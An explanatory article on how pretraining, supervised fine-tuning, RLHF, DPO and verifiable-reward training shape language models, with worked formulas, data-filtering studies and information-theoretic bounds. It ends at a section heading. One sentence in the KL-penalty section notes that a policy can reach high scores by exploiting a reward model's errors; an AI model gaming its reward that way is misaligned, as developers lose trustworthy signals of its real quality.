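# What supervised fine-tuning and RLHF add to a language model pretrained on internet text

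## What do pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF each train a model to do?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build assistants such as ChatGPT from these networks in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. The result is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into one that responds to requests. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce chosen answers to prompts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. In RLHF, the model writes its own answers, and human judgements of such answers determine which kinds become more probable.

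Pretraining uses trillions of words and word fragments, and post-training uses a tiny fraction of that. Yet much of what a user notices about an assistant, including that it answers at all, comes from post-training. The training objectives partly explain how such a small amount of data can have such a large effect.

### Predicting the next token

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, a language model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a passage of T tokens s₁ … s_T is

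loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

At each position, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave the token that came next. Using natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

A model with a low loss is good at estimating which text is likely to follow a given context. The loss distinguishes true continuations from false ones, and helpful ones from useless ones, only by how often each occurs in such a context. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of answers from several language models: "Do you know who the South African president is?" On the web, sentences like this appear in quizzes, language courses and forum posts. A base model might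 therefore continue the prompt with a question about the president of Namibia, or with a remark about a bet between brothers. It might also answer the question, since some pages do.

Early users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, worked around this by writing prompts as documents whose most likely continuation was the answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*: a list of questions and answers that ends with a question about the capital of California and a blank space for the answer. They call the language-modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a webpage is a different task from following a user's instructions.

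### Imitating an answer

A demonstration is a prompt x together with an answer y to imitate. For the South African question, a contractor might write: "The president of South Africa is Cyril Ramaphosa." SFT uses the pretraining loss again, but counts it on the answer only:

SFT loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The prompt serves as context and isn't counted in the loss. The model is still predicting text, now from a small corpus of questions followed by answers. Training raises the probability of the contractor's exact wording, including "The president of" as well as "Ramaphosa", and gives no credit for a correct paraphrase.

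This makes the loss an imperfect guide to what people want from the answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs (passes through the data). Their models were overfitting after the first epoch, as measured by loss on held-out demonstrations, but further epochs still improved people's ratings of the answers. Liu and colleagues add that good demonstrations are expensive, and that tone or harmlessness is hard to express as one correct answer. Comparing two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one.

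### From comparisons to a reward

PRISM contains two answers to the South African question. The answer from Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model, was "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4's answer was Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. In RLHF, both answers would normally be samples from the developer's own model, but the record would also consist of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

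To turn such records into a score, developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that raters choose A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is 1 higher and to 95% if it is 3 higher. Developers usually build the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. They train it to minimise −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) over all comparisons in which raters chose A. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves this loss unchanged, so only differences between rewards matter. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the contractors'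 demonstrations averaged 0.

Suppose the reward model now gives the Ramaphosa answer 1 and the Zuma answer 0. During reinforcement learning, the model under training (the policy) samples answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. No target wording exists at this stage. The policy π maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

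where π₀ is the starting model, normally the one that SFT produced. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely gave. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is only an estimate: a policy free to move anywhere can end up with answers that score well through the reward model's errors.

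### Where the RLHF objective leads

The objective has an exact optimum:

π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π⋆, the objective for a given prompt is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The policy doesn't affect Z(x), and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero when π = π⋆, so π⋆ is the optimum.

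Suppose the starting model learned mostly from text older than 2018 and gives only two answers to the South African question: Zuma with probability 0.99 and Ramaphosa with probability 0.01. The reward for Ramaphosa is higher by 1. At β = 0.1, the weight of the Ramaphosa answer is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Its weight becomes 220 against 0.99 for Zuma, which normalises to a probability of 0.996. Expected reward rises from 0.01 to 0.996, which outweighs the KL penalty of 0.46. At β = 0.2 the probability of Ramaphosa would reach 0.60, and at β = 1 it would stay below 0.03.

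In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that raters prefer the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time, but the optimal policy gives it 99.6% of the time. A low β can therefore make the model almost always give an answer that only a moderate majority of raters prefer. If the two answers had started out equally likely, β = 1 would have reproduced the raters' 73 to 27 split.

Under the formula, an answer with probability zero in the starting model stays at zero, whatever its reward. Real networks rarely assign an exact zero, but an answer at one in a trillion would still be at only about one in 45 million after the same multiplication by 22,000. Sampling becomes an obstacle at probabilities well above one in a trillion, because training can reward only answers that the model produces. The Ramaphosa answer, at 0.01, appears about once in a hundred samples, which is enough to learn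 from, but an answer at one in a trillion would practically never appear.

The formula describes the end point of unlimited optimisation, but real runs stop earlier. It also treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update on one prompt can change the starting odds on another.

### DPO, verifiable rewards and mid-training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put this into the Bradley–Terry model and Z(x) cancels, because both answers belong to the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

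DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)])

Training lowers this loss by making the preferred answer A more likely, relative to the rejected answer B, than it was at the start. It needs only a fixed set of comparisons and ordinary gradient descent, without sampling answers from the model during training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) still samples answers from the model but replaces human judgement with an automatic check. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes typical checks. A mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference after simplification and 0 otherwise, and code has to pass test cases. The update compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a push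 of +0.75 and each wrong one a push of −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every push is zero, and the team discards the group.

They also dropped the KL penalty and reported that this caused no instability or over-optimisation. Without the penalty, the optimal model gives only the highest-scoring answers. The starting model then affects the result through the answers it samples and how far training gets before it stops.

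Mid-training uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but on a smaller, chosen body of text. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and the team deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during this stage. A recent "base model" may therefore have been trained on a lot of text that resembles the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning, and comparisons between base and fine-tuned models have to account for that.

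### InstructGPT

InstructGPT, the set of OpenAI models described by Ouyang and colleagues, made SFT followed by RLHF the standard recipe. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and judged model outputs. The SFT training data had 12,725 prompts with demonstrated answers. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the prompts, and customers of OpenAI's API wrote the rest. The answers were short and totaled roughly 550,000 tokens, estimated by multiplying the counts by the average lengths.

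The reward model was trained on 33,207 prompts. For each one, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, or about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons in total. Reinforcement learning used another 31,144 customer prompts with no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

Raters then compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. The model trained with SFT but not RLHF ranked between the prompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

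The test prompts came from people already using earlier versions of InstructGPT, so the test may have favoured it. However, the results did not change significantly on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Raters who had produced no training data also had similar preferences to those who had.

Even so, people can prefer a model's answers without the model being more capable. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than the untuned GPT-3 of the same size. RLHF also lowered scores on some reading-comprehension and translation benchmarks, though mixing pretraining updates back in recovered most of the loss. I read the preference result more as a measure of how poorly next-token prediction suited customers' requests than as evidence that 13,000 demonstrations and some rankings can substitute for scale.

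### The data behind a recent model

Few leading developers disclose their training data. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, a news report from September 2026, names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that disclose neither their data nor their techniques. Olmo 3, from late 2025, comes with its training data and a count for every stage. The counts below are for the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons before answering.

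| Stage | Amount of data | Source of the target or reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | Web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens | Chosen text, including instruction data and reasoning |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | Long documents mixed with mid-training data |
| SFT | 2,253,916 examples | Answers by other models, mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
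| DPO | 200,000 prompts, one pair each | A strong model's answer preferred to a weak model's |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | Automatic checks, and a language model as judge for chat |

Olmo 3 used about 177 times as many SFT examples as InstructGPT, though many of them repeat a prompt with a different answer. The bigger change is that the answers and judgements come mostly from models and automatic checks instead of people. Other models wrote the demonstrations. For the comparisons, Ettinger and colleagues treated an answer from Qwen3 32B as the preferred one and an answer from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected one, without asking anyone which was better. In the reinforcement learning, automatic checks scored the answers to about four fifths of the prompts, and a language model judged the rest. The recipe resembles InstructGPT's but uses hardly any direct human feedback,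 so evidence from such models bears on RLHF only by analogy.

The amount of data is also a poor guide to effort. Training took about 47 days up to the end of the long-context stage. Post-training took about 9 more days, partly because the team ran its stages several times with different settings.

One of their experiments shows how much the objective matters when the text stays the same. A 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 70.3 across a set of benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on the Qwen3 32B answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO with those answers as the preferred half of each pair raised it to 72.9. The team guesses that imitating the answers no longer helped because they were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already learned from, but that the contrast with a much worse answer still provided a useful training signal.

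### Signal quality

How much a model can learn from its data therefore depends on signal quality as well as quantity. Signal quality is how relevant, accurate, detailed and broad the data's information about the desired behaviour is. Low-signal data is text from which a model can learn little about that behaviour, however much of it there is.

Relevance is how much the data concerns the behaviour wanted. A model can learn who South Africa's president is from a news page about the country's politics, but it learns very little from that page about how to reply to someone who asks. In the InstructGPT work, Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two collections of standard language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Raters judged both models slightly worse than the one trained on about 13,000 demonstrations. The team pointed out that such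 collections favour classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. They also suspected that the collections lacked variety.

Accuracy is whether the target or judgement is correct. A demonstration that names Zuma is inaccurate, and so is a faulty unit test that rejects a working program. Human comparisons are far from perfect, since InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Automatic checks also need to be verified. For much of their code data, Ettinger and colleagues ran model-written tests against a model-written solution, kept the problem only if the solution passed more than 80% of them, and discarded the tests it failed.

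Granularity is the size of the unit that a judgement applies to, which may be a whole answer, a passage, a step or a token. The PRISM rater chose GPT-4's answer as a whole, so the choice doesn't show whether the rater preferred it for the correct name, the advice to check a recent source, or just its greater length. A reward model has to learn this from many other comparisons. A demonstration supplies a target for every token but doesn't indicate which tokens matter.

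Coverage is the range of prompts and situations in the data. In a trial for Olmo 3's SFT stage, the team started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 more on following precise instructions. The score on IFEval, which tests that skill, rose from 35.7 to 70.4. The mathematics score stayed at about 74.5, and the score on a coding benchmark fell from 35.4 to 25.0.

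## How much useful signal does internet text contain?

Pretraining uses far more tokens than any later stage, but many of them teach a model little about how to answer a request. Some are impossible to predict. Others are easy to predict but irrelevant to the desired behaviour. Others come from false or badly reasoned text, where a model lowers its loss by reproducing the mistakes.

### Unpredictable tokens

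A web page might contain the words "Bob's favorite color is". The next word depends on Bob, and the text may say nothing else about him. If half of all such sentences continue with blue, a quarter with green and a quarter with red, the best possible model predicts those probabilities. Its average loss on the color is still 1.04 nats, and more data won't lower it.

This floor is the irreducible loss. If P is the true distribution of the next token and Q is the model's prediction, then

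average loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

The entropy H(P) is the loss of a perfect predictor, so training can reduce only the rest of the loss, the KL divergence. The entropy depends on the context. When the model has to predict Bob's favourite colour, for example, an earlier paragraph about Bob painting his whole house green would lower the entropy. Without such a clue, each text about a different Bob pushes the model towards that Bob's favourite colour. These pushes mostly cancel out and act as noise, which makes up a growing share of the training signal as the model gets better at everything else.

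### Irrelevant text

The footer of a web forum may include a notice that visitors cannot post attachments. A model soon learns to predict this notice almost perfectly, but that doesn't improve its answers to medical questions. The loss still gives a token in the notice the same weight as a token in a president's name.

Even well-written web pages rarely resemble an assistant's responses. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper by the data-curation company DatologyAI, estimates that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational, based on GPT-4o's labels for 10,000 random samples from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset. The most common kinds of web page are personal blogs, product pages and news articles.

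### False text

The largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck if you smash a mirror. The question comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly. Lin, Hilton and Evans call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is probable given the training text. GPT-3 also answered that 1,241 times 123 is 14,812, but the correct product is 152,643. Better prediction of the training text should correct the multiplication, but it may make the answer about the mirror worse.

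The results fit this explanation. The best GPT-3 setup was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, so the phrasing doesn't explain the decline. Some of the decline comes from the scoring. The smallest GPT-3 answered the mirror question with "You smash a mirror", which counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. GPT-3 was also wrong more often on this test than it would be in general, because for about half of the test the team discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently got right.

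A language model can imitate bad reasoning in internet text as easily as good reasoning. For example, when prompted with a question about what cold weather implies about global warming, GPT-3 output that global warming is a hoax.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) looked for false text in Common Crawl, the public web archive from which most open pretraining datasets are built. They searched for keywords from exam questions and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, college biology and medical genetics, they found 12 to 16 times as many supporting documents as contradicting ones. The check was small and covered subjects with rare keywords, and few people hold folk beliefs about medical genetics. The web is probably most misleading where a misconception is more popular than its correction,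 as in the mirror example.

### What breadth adds

People can turn almost any text task into the beginning of a document, as early GPT-3 users did with questions. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an English sentence followed by "translated to French is". Many web pages happen to contain such tasks. A bilingual menu gives a model practice in translation, a recipe that converts cups to grams in arithmetic, and a thread about an error message in debugging. These pages don't have to resemble an assistant's answer to be useful, because training on all of them updates the same parameters.

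The size of the web also makes up for a low concentration of useful text. If 2.7% of Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens were conversational, that would be about 150 billion tokens, or 270,000 times as much text as InstructGPT's demonstrations.

A broad corpus can't make Bob's colour predictable, and it only partly offsets falsehoods. It includes both the superstition about mirrors and pages that debunk it, so a model can learn both, and the prompt affects which one it produces. Lin and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt changed how often GPT-3 was truthful, but not how often its answers were both true and informative.

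### What people rarely publish

Some behaviour is scarce even in trillions of words of web text. Mathematicians publish their proofs but not their failed attempts, so a model trained on the proofs learns what finished mathematics looks like but sees few examples of someone noticing that an approach isn't working. Long tasks are also poorly recorded. A software repository keeps the final changes, but usually not the searches, commands and abandoned ideas that led to them. Debugging threads and lab notebooks do record such steps, but they tend to cover short stretches of work.

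Admissions of ignorance are scarce because people who don't know the answer to a forum question usually don't reply, so the question is nearly always followed by an attempt to answer it. Copying the few admissions that exist wouldn't teach a model when to admit ignorance, because they show what their writers didn't know, and the model may have learned more or less than they knew.

### Filtering the web

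Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that language models learn better and faster from educational content. He said the average web page was so "random and terrible" that it was unclear how earlier models had learned anything.

Results from Microsoft's phi models had already suggested that educational text is useful for training. *BeyondWeb* reports that these models, which had fewer than 2 billion parameters and were trained on a mixture of synthetic and web text, outperformed models up to ten times larger. Microsoft did not release the data, so outsiders couldn't tell how much each kind of text contributed.

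Penedo and colleagues tested educational filtering with FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the team trained a small classifier to reproduce the ratings. Keeping only the pages that the classifier scored at least 3 cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The team then trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data, on 350 billion tokens each. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 33% to 37%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over chance grew by half. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. A model trained on the filtered data reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the next-best open dataset needed about 300 billion, and so almost eight times as much training compute.

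DCLM, another filtered dataset from 2024, was built with a classifier that selects web pages resembling answers to instructions or explanations from Reddit. When Mohri and colleagues applied all of DCLM's filters to a sample of Common Crawl, 2.1% of the tokens remained.

Such classifiers don't simply select the text most like their good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier ranks a page by the ratio

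p(page | good examples) / p(page | ordinary web)

Suppose one type of page makes up 1 in 1,000 of the good examples and 1 in 1,000 of the web, and a rarer type makes up 1 in 10,000 of the good examples and 1 in a million of the web. The classifier prefers the rarer type because it is 100 times as common in the good examples as on the web, while the first type is equally common in both. In the team's experiments with 350-million-parameter models, stricter filtering mostly raised benchmark scores, but with several sets of good examples it also made the model worse at predicting those examples. The team concludes that filtering works mainly by removing noise. *CuraWeb* (2026) similarly reports that its filter rejects pages mostly for garbled or fragmented text and not for factual errors. Quality filters are therefore much better at removing irrelevant text than false text.

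Filtering also reduces coverage. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, law, film and travel. Models trained on it predict Wikipedia and academic papers better, but Reddit, Twitter and general web pages worse. *SmolLM2* (2025) found that FineWeb-Edu gave higher scores on exam-style benchmarks, while DCLM did better on two tests of common sense. A 60/40 mixture of the two nearly matched the better dataset on most of these tests.

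*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) argues that DCLM's quality classifier probably favours prose over pages with code. The team trained its best model on a mix of quality-filtered web text and code selected for diversity.

### Rewriting the web

Developers can have a language model rewrite a page instead of discarding it. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared many ways to do this in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models from scratch on 21 billion tokens each. In the rewriting runs, half of the text was FineWeb pages with high educational ratings, and the other half was rewrites of such pages by a 1-billion-parameter model.

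| Pretraining text | Average over 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| FineWeb pages with low ratings | 8.83 |
| FineWeb pages with high ratings | 11.82 |
| Half rewritten as textbook-style passages | 11.81 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| DCLM, without rewriting | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems with solutions | 15.31 |

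Training on pages rewritten as maths problems scored 3.5 points higher than training on the original pages, but most of the older rewriting methods failed to beat DCLM. A rewriter with 27 billion parameters did slightly worse than the one with 1 billion (14.76), so the gain doesn't seem to depend on a big model's knowledge. Some of the gain may come from practice with the benchmarks' formats, though, since they include school maths and questions about tables.

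An experiment in *BeyondWeb* suggests that poor web pages often contain usable information in an awkward form. A model trained on half good and half random web text averaged 45.6% on 14 benchmarks. Rewriting the random half raised the average to 48.6%, although the rewriter may have added some knowledge. The paper also claims that an 8-billion-parameter model needed 7.7 times fewer tokens with DatologyAI's data than with RedPajama to reach the same accuracy. But DatologyAI sells data curation, its source pages had already gone through DCLM's filters, and the token count leaves out the computation used to rewrite them.

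*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts the compute used for rewriting. It estimates the share of rewritten text that gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The best share rises from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 32% at 10²² FLOPs, because rewriting takes little compute compared with training a bigger model. By the paper's formula, the rewrites for a 22-billion-parameter model added less than 2% to its training compute. The rewrites lowered the model's average loss across 16 text sources by 7%, from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte.

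A third of that improvement came from a single source, a collection of code, and there was no improvement on C4, a general web dataset. The rewriter had also trained on code and maths data missing from the web corpus, so its rewrites may have included some information from that data. A second experiment mostly rules out this explanation. It used 5 billion tokens of web text and a rewriter the same size as the final model. The rewriter was pretrained on the same text, then fine-tuned on only 1,000 rewrites by a stronger model. For a model with 3 billion parameters, repeating the original text more than three times increased the loss, while adding rewrites gave a lower loss at every budget tested.

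Rewriting doesn't always take so little compute. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), producing the synthetic text took 27% of all compute for a 400-million-parameter model and 19% for one with 1.1 billion. The larger model kept its advantage after supervised fine-tuning on FLAN.

### The case for unfiltered text

Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset gives the best model when compute is unlimited. They took 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of various sizes on each for many epochs. The smallest models did better with filtered text. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the raw text eventually did better than those trained on any of the filtered versions. The test measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts, so training on raw web pages gave better results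 even for predicting clean and educational writing.

The team then added junk to the training data, starting with random sequences drawn from 10,000 made-up words. These hurt small models, but did less damage the larger the model was. The team also added extra web pages with their words in random order. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most amounts of these scrambled pages than without them. A scrambled page about France still has "Paris" near "France", which may be what the model learns from.

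Karpathy was right that models learn faster from educational text, but these experiments count against the idea that they learn almost nothing from the average page. A large model can learn from it but needs a lot of compute. At 1 billion parameters, models trained on raw text overtook those trained on moderately filtered text after about one epoch on the 670-million-token sample, three epochs on 2 billion tokens and ten on 10 billion. By extrapolation, the team estimates that on DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens, this would happen at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs so far. The estimate is very rough because the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample they tested.

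Filtering can be worthwhile at ordinary training budgets, even when text is scarce. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compared several passes over small, strictly filtered sets of German text with one pass over larger, less filtered sets. The small sets gave better results at every model size and token budget in the study.

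## How much information does each kind of training supply?

Token counts are a crude way to compare datasets, because a model learns almost nothing from a token to which it already gave a high probability. The bit, a unit from information theory, gives a finer measure. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, seeing something to which a model gave probability p supplies −log₂ p bits. If the model gave "Ramaphosa" a probability of 1%, seeing the name in a demonstration supplies 6.6 bits. At 50%, it would supply 1 bit. The pretraining loss is the same quantity measured in nats, and 1 bit equals 0.69 nats.

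The information a demonstration supplies is the sum of the information in its tokens. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines, 2025) puts the usual loss on language-model datasets at around 1 bit per token. At that rate, InstructGPT's 550,000 tokens of demonstrations held about 550,000 bits. That is how many bits it would take to memorise the contractors' exact wording, so it overstates what the model needed to learn from them.

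A preference comparison has two possible outcomes, so it supplies at most 1 bit. It supplies less when the reward model can already predict the outcome better than chance. If the model correctly predicts a 73% chance that raters will choose one answer, the comparison supplies 0.84 bits on average. At 95%, it supplies 0.29 bits. Rater error lowers the useful amount further.

A ranking supplies less information than its number of pairs suggests, because the pairs overlap. If A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt. Four answers form six pairs but have only 24 possible orders, so ranking them supplies at most 4.6 bits. Nine answers form 36 pairs but supply at most 18.5 bits. Ignoring ties, the upper limit for all 33,207 prompts is therefore between 152,000 and 613,000 bits, roughly as much as the demonstrations contained.

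A pass/fail reward also has two outcomes. If the model passes with probability p, the reward supplies on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 1%, a success supplies 6.6 bits and a failure 0.014, for an average of 0.08 bits per attempt. The table compares this with showing the model the right answer to a question, when that answer is one token long.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a pass/fail reward |
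|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

A demonstration loses its advantage if the developer has to find it by sampling from the model. At a pass rate of 1%, a success takes 100 attempts on average, so the 6.6 bits it supplies average 0.066 bits per attempt. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025), which gives short proofs of such limits, concludes that SFT on a model's own successful answers supplies at most about one bit per attempt, the same limit as for reinforcement learning.

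### Ceilings for whole training runs

In one of the Thinking Machines experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 32 times each. An automatic check marked each final answer right or wrong, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with RLVR, went through 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That makes 5.3 million attempts and at most 5.3 million bits.

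These ceilings hold even though each update changes millions or billions of parameters. The update for a rollout is the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by a single number, the advantage, which is the reward minus the average for the group. The gradient depends only on the model and the text it has just written, so all of the update's information about which answers are right comes from the advantage.

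The limit holds for policy-gradient methods with one reward at the end of each episode, the kind developers mostly use for language models, but not for all reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines notes that an algorithm that also learned to predict its environment might extract more information from each episode. Rewarding individual steps or tokens also raises the limit.

For MATH, even a ceiling of 320,000 bits is too high. If a problem has one right answer, its 32 rewards only show which of the sampled answers is right, or that none is. *sft v rl* proves that this leaves at most 33 possibilities, or 5.0 bits per problem. That lowers the ceiling for the run to about 50,000 bits, and further when several attempts end in the same answer. If all of R1-Zero's questions had a single right answer, its ceiling would fall from 5.3 million bits to 1.4 million.

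### How small a change can hold the result

If rewards supply so little information, a small change to the model should be able to store it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two thin trainable matrices, whose width is called the rank. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters instead of 8 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024 that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so such an adapter could hold around 6 million bits.

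Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B with RLVR on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, trying a range of learning rates for each adapter size. A rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. The team chose Llama because the developers of the Qwen models had included pretraining data to improve their maths. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave nearly identical learning curves for all ranks and for full fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning on two large sets of demonstrations, by contrast, low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, with smaller adapters falling behind sooner.

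Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, cut the number of trainable parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, fixes in advance the directions in which the weight matrices can change, so training sets only how far they move in each direction. Many layers can share the same few numbers. RLVR raised the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% with 13 trainable parameters, and to 95% with 120. SFT with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%.

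Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, the length of the instruction "Write out the whole answer". The training run had 90,000 rollouts, so the adapter stored far less information than the rewards could have supplied. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and training only had to change its style, perhaps by making its solutions longer.

Some of the 15-point gain may come from the test set-up. In another set-up, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised it to 91.8%. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. Across six maths benchmarks, including GSM8K, the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 parameters and to 53.2 with 196. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same result, and very small adapters helped only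 larger models. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found similar compressibility in programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries as well as maths. They trained models with RLVR and ordinary LoRA adapters, then trained TinyLoRA adapters to reproduce the result and rounded the parameters to a few values. The small adapters kept 84–97% of the accuracy and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. The copying step used on-policy distillation, which gives feedback on every token, so the experiment shows how little space the result needs but not that training on rewards alone would have produced it.

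A small adapter also has little room to memorise its training problems. Zhu and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Suppose an adapter takes C bits to write down in a code fixed beforehand, and it was trained on m problems with many sampled answers to each. Except with probability δ, its accuracy on new problems of the same kind is below its training accuracy by no more than about

√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

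The bound is 10 percentage points for 208 bits, 7,500 problems and δ = 0.05. For 3 million 16-bit parameters, it is about 4,700 percentage points, too large to guarantee anything. In the team's own experiments, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the base model, so memorisation can't account for all of the improvement.

If the number of bits determined how large an adapter has to be, more detailed rewards should need larger adapters. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning whether the model received one reward per answer, per reasoning step or per token. This is only weak evidence against using bits to choose an adapter's size. Each run had just 1,600 rollouts, which may not have filled even a rank-1 adapter, and with 100 test problems the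 accuracy was uncertain by about 5 points.

### The case that reinforcement learning is inefficient
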